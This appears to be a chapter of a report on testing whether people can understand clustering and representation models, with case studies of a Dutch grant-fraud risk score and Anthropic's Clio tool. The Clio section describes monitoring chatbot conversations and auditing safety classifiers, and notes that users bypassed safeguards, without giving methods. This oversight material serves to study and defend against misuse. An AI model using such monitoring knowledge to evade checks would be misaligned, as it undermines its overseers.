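Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, introduced two tests of whether people can make sense of a model's topics. In one, word intrusion, a person sees the five most probable words of a topic and one intruder, in random order, and tries to pick out the intruder. Given "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people choose "apple", because the others are animals. Given "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", people can only guess, and about one in six will be right. The researchers draw the intruder at random from words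 that are improbable in this topic but probable in another, so it is unlikely to belong to the topic and won't stand out merely for being rare.

A topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder. Chang and colleagues had eight crowdworkers do each set of tasks. For one topic from the *New York Times*, seven of the eight chose "taxis" over words such as "committee", "legislation" and "republican", although "taxis" was one of the topic's own words. The result showed that the word made no sense to readers as part of that topic.

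In topic intrusion, the person reads the title and first few sentences of a document and sees four topics, each as a list of eight words. Three are the topics with the most weight in the model's description of the document, and the fourth, the intruder, is a random topic with little weight. For an article about a museum's new wing, the topics might be painting, construction, fundraising and baseball, and the person should pick baseball.

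A correct choice scores 0, and a wrong one scores the logarithm of the ratio of the intruder's weight to the chosen topic's weight. If the intruder is baseball, with a weight of 0.02, and the reader picks painting, with a weight of 0.4, the score is ln(0.02/0.4), or about −3.0. Picking a topic that the model barely used would give a score closer to 0. People's choices matched the model well for a Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, and badly for the article "Book", which covers history, science and commerce.

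Neither test needs an answer key, because the researcher knows which item they planted. But the tests measure only whether a group makes sense to people. Suppose k-means splits the evenly spaced numbers 1 to 6 into two clusters, 1 to 3 and 4 to 6. Someone shown 1, 2, 3 and 6 will probably pick out 6 as the intruder, so the lower cluster passes even though the data contain no groups. The same cluster would fail if the intruder were 4.

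Chang and colleagues used the tests to compare three kinds of topic model. At the time, developers usually judged such models by how well they predicted the words of unseen documents. The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together, generally predicted best, but people scored lowest on the tests of its topics. The test may be partly responsible, because an intruder can come from a closely related topic, which makes it hard to spot.

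### Automatic scores pick different winners

Tests on people are slow, so developers turned to automatic coherence scores, which measure how often a topic's words occur near each other in a large collection of text. The most common is normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For two words a and b, it is:

NPMI = log[P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))] ÷ −log P(a, b)

P(a) is the probability that the word a appears in a short stretch of text, typically ten words, and P(a, b) is the probability that both a and b appear in it. Suppose each word appears in 1% of stretches. If the words are unrelated, they appear together in 0.01% of stretches and score 0. If they appear together in 0.5%, they score 0.74, and if they always appear together, they score 1. The topic's score combines the scores for all pairs of its top words.

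Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, reviewed 40 papers that each presented a new topic model based on neural networks. All 40 claimed more coherent topics than earlier models had produced, but none had tested this systematically on people. The team then compared two neural models with an older one, using at least 15 crowdworkers for each topic. One of the neural models scored clearly highest on NPMI, an automatic measure of coherence. People also did better at finding intruders in its topics, but they gave higher ratings to the older model's topics. Even with the best automatic score, about a fifth of the significant differences between models did not appear in people's judgments.

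People's scores are also flawed, because they depend on what each person knows. One topic from the *New York Times* came from its property listings and included "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "listed" and "broker". Another came from its obituaries and included "condolences", "mourns", "heartfelt" and "board of directors". Only 23% of the crowdworkers found the intruder for each topic, little more than the 17% expected from guessing. Someone who worked at the newspaper would probably have recognised both topics. An outside auditor is often in the same position as the crowdworkers, so a group that makes no sense to the auditor may still be a good one.

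In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) had ten philosophy undergraduates judge topics from 16,917 articles on the philosophy of science, with five students on each of two tests. Although these readers knew the field, their results still didn't match the automatic scores. Of six methods, Top2Vec had the highest coherence scores, but the students found only 69% of the intruders in its topics, the lowest share. They found the highest share, 90%, in the topics from BERTopic, which had the second-lowest coherence scores.

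Students did slightly worse when the intruder was close in meaning to the topic's words, and the intruders for BERTopic and Top2Vec were probably easier. Correcting for this did not change the ranking of the methods, though the margins of error were wide.

Topics can pass word intrusion and still overlap, as the Bluesky clusters "Idiot accusations" and "Stupidity mockery" appear to. Prouteau and colleagues therefore devised a second test, topic word mixing, in which a student sees eight words and decides whether they come from one topic or two. Half of the tasks show the top eight words of a single topic, and the other half show the top four words of each of two similar topics. Of the six methods, Top2Vec did best on this test and worst on word intrusion. A developer who runs both tests and reports only one could therefore present Top2Vec as either the best or the worst method, so an auditor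 should ask which other tests the developer tried.

### Predicting what the model will do

A person who has understood a cluster should be able to say which new items belong in it. Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2025), in *ProxAnn*, turned this into a test for clusters of documents:

1. The person reads seven documents and 15 keywords from one cluster and writes a label for it.
2. They read seven more documents and score from 1 to 5 how well each one fits the label.
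3. They rank those seven documents by how well they represent the label.

The researchers then compare the answers with the model's scores for the same documents. Someone who has labelled a cluster of American laws "healthcare" might give a coronavirus act a 5 and a meat inspection act a 3. This task is harder than spotting an intruder, because the person has to work out both what the cluster is about and what falls outside it.

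To check that the instructions were clear, the team first tried the test on six groups of articles taken from Wikipedia's own categories. People's agreement with each other, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), was 0.80 for the scores and 0.86 for the ranking. For clusters made by real models, average agreement ranged from 0.31 to 0.74, so the disagreement probably came from muddled clusters rather than a confusing task. People also tended to agree more with each other than with the model. When readers agree on what a cluster means but the model sorts new documents differently, the model is most likely sorting them incorrectly. Of the three methods in the study, a 20-year-old program called MALLET did at least as well as the two newer ones.

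Researchers have run similar tests on the units of image networks. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people images that activate a unit strongly beside images that barely activate it. They then asked them which of two new photographs would also activate the unit strongly. The network was a supervised classifier, but the test would work for any network with similar units, including an unsupervised one.

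Participants chose correctly 92% of the time when the examples were real photographs, 82% when they were feature visualizations, and close to the 50% expected from guessing when there were no examples. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. The main experiment had only 10 participants, but a second one with 23 gave the same result and showed no significant difference between experts and lay people. A developer who wants to show a non-specialist what a unit responds to should therefore start with real examples. However, the scores are close to the best anyone could expect, because the researchers chose new photographs that activate the unit either very strongly or hardly at all.

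The choice is harder when both options show the same photograph with a different part covered, as in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023). The person then has to know which part of the image the unit responds to. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) reports a test with pairs of altered images, in which feature visualizations gave a substantial advantage over no examples but not over real photographs.

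In a test with two options, people can score above chance by eliminating the wrong option, even if they don't know what the unit responds to. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured this effect by repeating an earlier experiment with moderately activating examples in place of strongly activating ones. The moderate examples reveal almost nothing about the unit, so participants should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% on one network, ResNet-50, and 53.6% on another, ViT-B/32, because they could still see what the unit does not respond to. In the original experiment, ResNet-50 had seemed easier to understand, with a score of 83% against 80% for ViT-B/32. But strongly activating examples raised scores by only 23 points on ResNet-50, compared with more than 26 on ViT-B/32, which reverses the ranking.

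Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants cannot answer by ruling out options. Participants saw nine photographs that activate a feature, with the active areas marked, and a feature visualization. They then either clicked where the feature would fire on a new photograph or described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence. The score for a click depends on how the activation at the chosen spot ranks among all the pixels of the photograph. If the photograph's average activation is at the 70th percentile, a click on a pixel of that level scores 0.5. A click at the 85th percentile, halfway between the 70th and the 100th, scores 0.75.

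The team analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants on six image models. Median scores for clicking ranged from 0.71 to 0.86, and people did best on a model trained with labels. They felt most confident about DINOv2, a model trained without labels, but their clicking scores were lowest on it and their descriptions agreed least. An auditor who feels sure of what a feature means may therefore be wrong, and should test the interpretation on new images before relying on it. Features that fired in a small, distinct area were generally easier to understand than those spread over the whole scene, though six models are few for this comparison.

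### Language models in place of human judges

Good tests on people take a long time. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants named an image feature from five examples and then predicted how strongly it would fire in each of 16 patches of ten other images. The researchers limited the study to two features, one for bare branches and one for water, because those took 25 minutes on average. The sparse autoencoder in *DECODE* (2026), a study of machine-written feature descriptions, has 16,384 features. At the same pace, one participant would need about 3,400 hours to complete the test for all of them.

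Researchers increasingly give language models the tasks designed for people. *Contextualized Topic Coherence Metrics* (2023), an early example, gave a chatbot a topic's words and asked it to list any intruders, meaning words that didn't belong. If it listed two out of ten, the topic scored 0.8. But the researchers had not planted an intruder, so there was no right answer, and the score was only the chatbot's opinion of the topic.

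ProxAnn is a stronger test because the language model does the same labelling and scoring tasks as people, so the researchers can compare their answers. They calculated the probability that the model's answers were at least as close to the human consensus as a randomly chosen person's. For scoring single documents, this probability was 0.56 on Wikipedia articles and 0.65 on American bills for a small version of GPT-4o, but only 0.22 and 0.30 for Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. NPMI, the usual automatic score, had essentially no relationship with people's judgments. These language models are now old, and current ones may well do better.

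Hoyle and colleagues acknowledge that ProxAnn replaces only one annotator. Disagreement among several annotators is a strong sign of a bad cluster, and a single simulated annotator can't show it. The human annotators in the comparison were also crowdworkers reading English, so the results may not apply to specialists or other languages.

Language models that replace human judges of feature descriptions have been checked less thoroughly. In *RouterInterp* (2026), two people and a language model labelled the same 150 examples, and the model agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other. *ScopeSAE* (2026) uses GPT-4o to rate 100 features per method by fixed criteria, and also compares these ratings with human ones.

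Agreement with people on a sample doesn't rule out other problems. *DECODE* warns that a model may favour text it wrote itself, and tries to limit this by having the scoring model classify examples rather than judge quality, because classifying depends less on taste. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that most of the variation in automatic scores comes from choices in the set-up, including the length limit for a description, the model that writes it and the exact wording.

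A score may also depend very little on the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) trained a small model to predict from a description and a snippet of text which words make a feature fire, then trained it again with the description left blank. An auditor could request this simple control for any automatic score. If the model does nearly as well without descriptions, it can get most of the answers from the snippets alone, and a high score is poor evidence that the description is good.

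A language model can stand in for human readers to help a developer check whether a description fits the data. Even if it does this perfectly, an auditor still needs to know whether people understand the description, and only people like the intended readers can show that. The model has read far more than a compliance officer has, and may find a description clear that the officer can't follow.

### Steering the model to a target

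In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) asked people to match a target image by adjusting the dimensions of a learned representation. The screen shows the target, a second image, and a slider for each dimension. When the person moves a slider, the decoder immediately redraws the second image, and a percentage shows how closely it matches the target. The person has to reach a set percentage, 90% in the first experiment, but may skip a target after trying for 30 seconds.

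Someone who knows that one slider controls size and another controls height can set each of them once, but anyone else has to experiment. Ross and colleagues expected people to learn what the sliders control while doing the task, as long as each slider controls something meaningful.

The first experiment used artificial data, so that the researchers knew what a good representation would look like. One set consisted of simple shapes that differ in five properties: shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. The other consisted of curves with 64 points, each calculated from:

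x = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅)

Here, t is the position along the curve. The five z values set the curve's slope and height, and the size, frequency and starting point (phase) of a wave added to it. The researchers built an interpretable model whose five dimensions are exactly these properties. They compared it with a plain autoencoder, whose dimensions mix the properties together, and with a variational autoencoder, whose training tends to separate them somewhat.

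Ninety crowdworkers took part, 15 for each combination of data set and task. Each person in the slider task tried to reach five targets with every model.

| Targets reached | Interpretable model | Variational autoencoder | Plain autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 75% | 51% | 15% |
| Curves | 83% | 63% | 34% |

The gaps between the interpretable model and the plain autoencoder are far too large to be due to chance, even with only 15 people per data set. People also found the interpretable model easier. On shapes, they rated its difficulty at 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.9 for the plain autoencoder.

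### How a simpler task misled

The other crowdworkers saw one curve or shape and had to say whether a hidden dimension had a low, medium or high value. The screen also showed example images with different values of that dimension, in one of two layouts. When the examples were sorted into low, medium and high, people scored 81% on curves from the plain autoencoder and 65% on curves from the interpretable model. Guessing would give 33%. Someone who ran only this test would have concluded that the plain autoencoder was easier to understand.

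People who thought aloud while doing the task showed that they were matching pictures without trying to learn what the dimension meant. One described the approach as "blind trust" in "visual matching". This worked well for the plain autoencoder, because its examples of a high value sometimes all looked alike. Some questions about the interpretable model were nearly impossible to answer, because a wave repeats after a full cycle. A phase near zero and a phase near the maximum produce almost the same curve, so even someone who understood phase perfectly would have to guess between "low" and "high".

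Ross and colleagues set a strict threshold because they had run 435 statistical tests, and the 16-point difference did not meet it. The plain autoencoder may therefore not really be easier, even at this task. On shapes, the same quiz put the models in the right order, with 75% for the interpretable model and 61% for the plain autoencoder. The experiment does show that people can get most answers right on a model they don't understand. A developer who reports that 81% of staff passed a quiz on a clustering should also report what the staff would have scored by matching pictures.

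Trial and error can help people in the slider task too. Students who did the task with handwritten digits often gave up on understanding the plain autoencoder and moved one slider at a time while watching the percentage. One said this took so little thought that they could hold a conversation while doing it. But it was slow, so the time limit matters. Ross and colleagues also found that people improved most consistently with practice on the interpretable models. When ten students could label the sliders, different students often gave similar labels to the sliders of the model they found easiest.

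A model that can draw only a few different images might also be easier to steer by luck. This probably explains some of the differences, but not the result for curves, where the interpretable model could draw every curve exactly and still did best.

### Whom the results leave out

The second large experiment used handwritten digits, which have no known list of underlying properties. Another 105 crowdworkers, 15 for each version of the model, each tried to reach seven targets. They needed a 75% match and could skip a target after 45 seconds.

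| Model | Dimensions | Targets reached |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 5 | 38% |
| Variational autoencoder | 5 | 40% |
| InfoGAN | 5 | 51% |
| β-TCVAE | 5 | 62% |
| β-TCVAE trained with digit labels | 5 | 73% |
| Plain autoencoder | 10 | 35% |
| β-TCVAE trained with digit labels | 10 | 71% |

InfoGAN and β-TCVAE are designed to make each dimension represent a separate property. The most successful model was trained with digit labels, so it was not fully unsupervised, and people could choose the digit with a button before adjusting its style. Without labels, the best result was 62%. Developers may therefore make a representation much easier to operate by labeling even one important property.

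The percentages count only people who reached at least one of the seven targets. Ross and colleagues excluded the others to remove people who had not noticed the buttons or had given up. They kept 88% of participants for the ten-dimensional model trained with labels, but only 42% for the ten-dimensional plain autoencoder. If the excluded people are counted as reaching no targets, the rate falls from 71% to about 62% for the model trained with labels and from 35% to about 15% for the plain autoencoder. The exclusions therefore made the hardest model look much better than it was. An auditor reading a study like this should check how many people the researchers excluded from each condition.

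Ten dimensions is also very few. The X-ray autoencoder from the first section has a hundred, and Ross and colleagues suspect that people may be unable to understand representations of that size unless only a few dimensions matter at a time. The task also needs a decoder, which rules out models such as PubMedCLIP. Finally, it needs a measure of similarity that people accept. Eight of the ten students complained that the percentage didn't match how similar two digits looked to them, and choosing a measure for medical records or job interviews would be harder still.

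Almost all the participants were crowdworkers or students. Most of the crowdworkers had a university degree, and the students in the think-aloud sessions came from computer science mailing lists, so they may have found sliders and percentages more natural than a compliance officer would. Everyone also knew the target, whereas an overseer usually has to notice that something is wrong without a picture of the right answer on the screen.

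## How has clustering been used to audit real systems?

The participants in those experiments were given a target to reach, but auditors of a working system often don't know what to look for. Some have used clustering to find out. In the Netherlands, a government formula scored students for fraud risk, and researchers clustered those students to see whether the formula treated some groups worse than others. Anthropic clusters chatbot conversations so that its safety staff can spot misuse. In both cases clustering is a tool for the audit, and people still have to interpret the clusters.

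### The Dutch student-grant score

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant than those who live at home. From 2012 to 2023, the education agency DUO scored recipients on the risk that they were not entitled to it. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give the formula:

risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance + adjustment)

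The education factor ran from 0.8 for university students to 1.2 for the lower levels of vocational education. Younger students and those registered close to their parents got more points, and the adjustment added as many as 30 points for some students over 20. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk. Without the adjustment, a 21-year-old living 3 km from their parents had 65 points. Multiplying by the education factor gave a score of 52 (medium risk) for a university student and 78 (high risk) for a student in lower vocational education.

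DUO employees then worked through the students in order of score and chose whom to investigate. The formula scored more than 350,000 students. According to DutchNews.nl (2024), officials visited almost 27,000 students and accused almost 10,000 of fraud.

Ethnicity was not in the formula, but people affected by the checks suspected it played a part. DutchNews.nl's *Student finance body ignored signs of ethnic profiling* (2023) reports that lawyers in two court cases, in 2021 and 2022, raised the concern directly with DUO. One accused student had noticed that most of the 29 other recipients of the same email came from ethnic minorities.

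### Why the data on ethnicity were missing

European data-protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, so DUO could not compare groups directly. Earlier investigators had relied on surnames and their own assessments, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). In May 2024 Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, supplied group-level counts of grant recipients by origin, rounded to the nearest ten. Private organisations cannot request such counts, according to an early version of *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025).

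Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) reports that 22% of the students who received the grant in 2014 had a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe. These students were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk score.

### How bias-aware clustering works

Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit organisation, also wanted to know whether an auditor without those counts could have found the problem. It used hierarchical bias-aware clustering, a method that Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya published in 2021. The auditor first chooses a bias measure, which in this case was whether the formula had scored a student as high risk. The algorithm then works as follows:

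1. Put all the students in one cluster.
2. Among the clusters it has not yet tried to split, choose the one in which the bias measure varies most.
3. Split that cluster in two by the students' education, age and distance from their parents.
4. Keep the split if both halves are large enough.
5. Repeat until no cluster is left to try.

A yes-or-no measure varies most when half the answers are yes. If 50% of one cluster and 10% of another are high risk, the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.3, so the algorithm splits the first cluster.

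Holstege and colleagues made the split with k-modes, a version of k-means for categorical data. A cluster's centre is the most common value of each variable among its members, and a student's distance from the centre is the number of variables on which the two differ.

The published procedure also requires at least one half to have an average bias as high as the undivided cluster's. This is always true, because the average of the whole lies between the averages of its halves, so in practice the minimum cluster size determines when the splitting stops. Holstege and colleagues tried four minimum sizes, from 5,000 to 30,000 students, and kept the one that gave the best-separated clusters.

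### Guarding against false alarms

An algorithm that searches for differences will find some by chance. Holstege and colleagues therefore formed the clusters using 80% of the students and tested the differences on the held-out 20%. When they simulated data in which the bias measure had the same average everywhere, the clusters still differed substantially in the data used to form them, but the differences disappeared in the held-out data.

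Testing several clusters also raises the risk of a false alarm. If an auditor runs five independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each test has to meet a 1% threshold, which brings the overall chance back to about 5%. However, the auditor will then miss more real differences, as also happened in the simulations.

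### The three clusters of 2014

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 56,354 | 123,203 | 35,042 |
| Scored as high risk | 3% | 19% | 50% |
| Non-European migration background (estimated) | 10% | 17% | 41% |
| Typical members | University students living far from their parents | Students in higher professional education | Vocational students living closer to their parents |

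In the held-out data, 49% of the people in cluster 3 had a high-risk score, compared with 14% of everyone else. This difference is far too large to be due to chance.

The algorithm did not use migration background, so Holstege and colleagues calculated the percentage of students with a non-European background in each cluster afterwards. Four types of education, five age groups and eight distance bands make 160 combinations, and all students with the same combination are in the same cluster. The team obtained the share for each combination from Statistics Netherlands, then averaged the shares for each cluster, weighted by the number of students.

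### A high percentage in a small cluster

Multiplying each percentage by the size of its cluster shows that most students with a non-European background are not in cluster 3, though someone who sees 41% next to 10% and 17% could easily conclude that they are.

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with a non-European background | 5,600 | 20,900 | 14,400 | 40,900 |
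| Share of all such students | 14% | 51% | 35% | 100% |
| Students scored as high risk | 1,700 | 23,400 | 17,500 | 42,600 |
| Share of all such students | 4% | 55% | 41% | 100% |

Cluster 2 contains more of both groups because it is three and a half times as large as cluster 3. If the government had compensated only cluster 3, it would have left out about two thirds of the students with a non-European background. It would also have paid about 20,700 students with a Dutch or other European background, who make up 59% of the cluster.

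### What the clusters add to the formula

The formula based the score mainly on education, age and distance, and the algorithm grouped students by the same three variables, so the clusters were almost bound to differ in score. For example, no university student living more than 10 km from their parents could reach 60 points at any age, and cluster 1 consists entirely of university students, most of whom live far from home. The test would have shown a significant difference even if the formula had affected students of every origin equally.

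The difference in migration background is much more informative, but it came from Statistics Netherlands figures. Without those figures, an auditor would have learned only that vocational students living near their parents tended to get high scores, which anyone could have read from the formula.

Clustering should be more useful when the formula is secret or has dozens of variables. Algorithm Audit points out that the clustering algorithm found similar groups without access to the formula's logic. That is encouraging, but the auditors already knew about the fault. One such case is weak evidence of how often the method would find an unknown fault, or how many harmless differences it would flag.

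### Different settings and missing students

In May 2024, Algorithm Audit published an earlier run on the same students, with a minimum cluster size of 25,000. It also produced three clusters, of 58,362, 129,041 and 27,196 students, with 3%, 21% and 53% scored as high risk. The results were broadly similar, but in this run the third cluster contained only students from the higher vocational levels. An auditor who looked only at that flagged cluster would have missed the students at the lower levels, who had the largest education factor in the formula and of whom 63.3% had a non-European background.

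Both runs left out 34,050 students whose risk was "unknown", for instance because DUO had no address for their parents. This was common among refugees and other migrants. About 54,700 grant recipients had a non-European background in 2014, and the three clusters contain about 40,900 of them, so roughly a quarter were not in any cluster.

Two results for 2019 differ, but they can both be right because only one includes students without a score. Among students with a score, Holstege and colleagues found two clusters, with 17% and 46% of students scored as high risk and an estimated 14% and 36% with a non-European background, which looks like the same bias as in 2014. Among all recipients, Algorithm Audit found that students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk score, because so many of them had no known parental address.

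The clusters also did not cover what happened after the scoring. Students with a non-European background were 6.2 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be selected by hand for a check in 2014, and 3.6 times as likely in 2019. Algorithm Audit found no indication that prejudiced officials were the cause, and notes that work instructions, such as one to skip student housing, could also produce a bias. To look for this disparity with clustering, an auditor would have to use selection for a check as the bias measure.

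### What people have to decide

Bias-aware clustering can flag a group of similar people whom a system treats differently from everyone else, but it cannot establish that the difference is unlawful. Under EU law, a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group may be justified if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, and someone has to judge whether it does.

Algorithm Audit gives this judgment to a commission of experts. *An expert-led, deliberative audit informed by a quantitative bias scan* describes how this worked for a model that classifies tweets as true or false. The clustering showed that the model more often misclassified true tweets as false when they came from users with verified profiles, more followers and more engagement. The team repeated the analysis with 162 settings, got the same findings, and turned those findings into questions for four academics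 and two civil society organisations.

The commission concluded that there was a low risk of proxy discrimination, in which a neutral variable stands in for a protected one. It considered the difference in treatment justifiable under certain conditions. According to OECD's *Unsupervised bias detection tool*, Algorithm Audit publishes such advice so that journalists, policymakers and the people affected can examine the reasoning.

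This seems a sensible division of labour. A statistician working alone might have reported the difference as discrimination, although popular users with verified profiles are not obviously a group the law protects. However, Algorithm Audit had trained the model itself as a demonstration, so no organisation had to act on the advice.

In the student-grant case, the government apologised on 1 March 2024, before the figures from Statistics Netherlands were available, and later announced €61 million in compensation. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) calls the system discriminatory and lists vocational students among those disadvantaged. An auditor could have identified that group from the clusters without any data on ethnicity. Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reports that a state commission has since advised the government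 to stop data-driven profiling and to check people at random or check everyone.

The clustering tool is also available as a web application for people who can't program. Holstege and colleagues did not test whether these users interpret the clusters correctly.

### Clustering chatbot conversations

Overseers of a chatbot have too many conversations to read, and some problems don't show up in any single conversation. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) describes an AI coach for therapy clients. A separate language model checks each conversation for signs of danger, and the client's therapist gets an alert if it finds any. According to the paper, these checks can't show whether the system works as intended across thousands of conversations.

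Anthropic built a tool for this wider view in 2024. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. Another model turns the summaries into learned representations, and k-means groups them, sometimes into thousands of clusters.
3. A language model reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and a description.
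4. The software arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, which staff can browse as a tree or a two-dimensional map.

At 2024 prices, Anthropic could process 100,000 conversations for about $49.

Staff look for suspicious titles. Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024) quotes one example, "generate misleading content for campaign fundraising emails". In one case, many accounts had asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found that they were coordinated, and removed them.

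Clio also helped staff audit the classifiers that flag harmful conversations. Claude rated how concerning each conversation was, and the team compared the average rating in each cluster with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The classifiers were wrongly flagging advice on CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and missing many translations of sexually explicit text. The comparison treats Claude's ratings as correct. Their rank correlation with human ratings was 0.84 on 200 conversations, which is good but leaves room for errors.

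For research, Clio removes small clusters and any summaries that contain private details. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* adds that employees doing this research can't see the original conversations. But when safety staff run Clio, it keeps the small clusters, and a few authorised people can trace a cluster back to individual accounts.

### How well did Clio work?

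| What the team tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Recovering the topics of 19,476 artificial conversations | 94% correct |
| Recovering the topics of 19,488 artificial conversations about harmful subjects | 84% correct |
| Accuracy of 200 conversation summaries | 96% accurate |
| Titles of clusters of ordinary conversations | 99% accurate |
| Titles of clusters of flagged conversations | 96% accurate |
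| Conversations that did not clearly belong in their cluster | 3% on average |

These are strong results, but Claude wrote the artificial conversations from lists of topics, and real ones are probably messier. The 84% is more relevant to safety staff than the 94%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to overlapping categories and to Claude's reluctance to write about harmful subjects. Incorrect titles for flagged conversations were usually too vague about the type of harm.

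Because of the 3% that may not belong, banning every account in a cluster would punish some users for something they hadn't done. Anthropic therefore doesn't act automatically on clusters alone.

Tamkin and colleagues also found that conversations form a continuum rather than separate types, so the number of clusters isn't a fact about the users. Because Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, it can miss a single case of extreme misuse. An auditor can't conclude from the absence of a cluster about weapons that nobody asked about them.

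### Privacy and outside access since 2024

Later research has focused on whether cluster descriptions leak private information. In the original tests, a language model flagged private information in about 10% of raw conversations but in none of the final cluster descriptions. *Urania* (2025) argues that this protection is hard to guarantee because it depends on how the language models behave. It proposes a version with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can change the output. *CanaryBench* (2026) stress-tests cluster summaries for leaks, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how private information could be extracted from Clio's output. Stronger privacy usually means less detail about small groups, which may be the ones an auditor most wants to see.

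Anthropic has also run analyses for outside partners, including Stanford and Oxford, under the name Anthropic Insights. Anthropic reports that it redacted or removed 1.9% of the clusters it reviewed for Stanford and 3.33% for Oxford, and briefly gave a reason each time. In clusters that described misuse, it redacted only the parts about how users had bypassed its safeguards. The share is small, but an auditor of those safeguards would need those redacted details.

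## Do explanations help non-specialists find a system's faults?

Auditors who cluster students or chatbot conversations still have to decide which clusters point to a fault. An explanation helps if it improves those decisions. Evaluators can measure this by counting the faults people find, the false alarms they raise, and the interventions they get right.

Gaube and colleagues describe three levels of effective oversight, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI fails. In error detection, the person notices a bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

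Suppose an employer sorts interview transcripts into 20 clusters. Five are faulty because their transcripts have only garbled recordings in common. One overseer checks the clusters without descriptions, and another gets a fluent description of each.

| | Without descriptions | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty clusters found (of 5) | 3 | 3 |
| Sound clusters flagged by mistake (of 15) | 3 | 3 |
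| Correct interventions | 2 | 2 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Each overseer correctly orders new transcripts for two of the faulty clusters but wrongly marks down the applicants in the third. The descriptions may have made things worse, because the more confident overseer is less likely to recheck the 14 unflagged clusters, two of which are faulty. Judged by a questionnaire, the descriptions would still appear successful. Counting only the faults found would also mislead, since someone who flags all 20 clusters finds every fault but raises 15 false alarms.

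### Empty explanations

An empty explanation has the form of an explanation but adds no information. For example, "This applicant is in cluster 2 because the answers resemble others in cluster 2" would be true of any cluster.

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested how people respond to such explanations. Their 189 participants chose the age at which fictional Americans should claim their state pension. They practised on ten scenarios, seeing the best answer after each, then did ten more without help. One third saw only the answers. Another third also got an empty explanation, for instance that filing at 70 would bring this person the most money in the long run. The rest got a real explanation, for instance that someone likely to live long should file later to get higher monthly payments.

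| Explanation during practice | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Empty | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Real | 2.95 | 2.52 |

People who had read real explanations did significantly better in the test than people who had read empty ones. They also earned larger bonuses for accuracy than people who had read no explanations, though the difference in average error between these two groups could be due to chance. People who had read empty explanations did no better than people who had read none, but they were as satisfied with the AI agent as people who had read real ones.

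Other experiments also suggest that appearances strongly affect how people judge a system. Shymanski and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues of a system that recommended healthy choices, in which empty explanations raised trust as much as real ones did. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, told people that an adaptive AI was helping them with word puzzles. There was no AI, but people who believed there was one expected to do better, and they still expected this after finishing the puzzles.

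People don't accept every explanation they are given. In another 2019 study that Shymanski and colleagues cite, Nourani and colleagues showed people heatmaps of the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a model, and people's confidence depended on whether the heatmaps were meaningful. But anyone can compare a heatmap with the picture, while a compliance officer who reads a statement about dimension 37 has nothing to compare it with.

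### When a proxy task points the wrong way

Proxy tasks can mislead because they make people study explanations that they might ignore at work. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested this with photographs of 24 meals. The question was whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients, and a simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time. The explanation was four photographs of similar meals for half of the meals and a list of the main ingredients for the rest.

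In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, 65 other people saw the AI's answer and the explanation, then judged the meal for themselves.

| | Example photographs | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: people who preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
| Real task: people who preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |
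| Real task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

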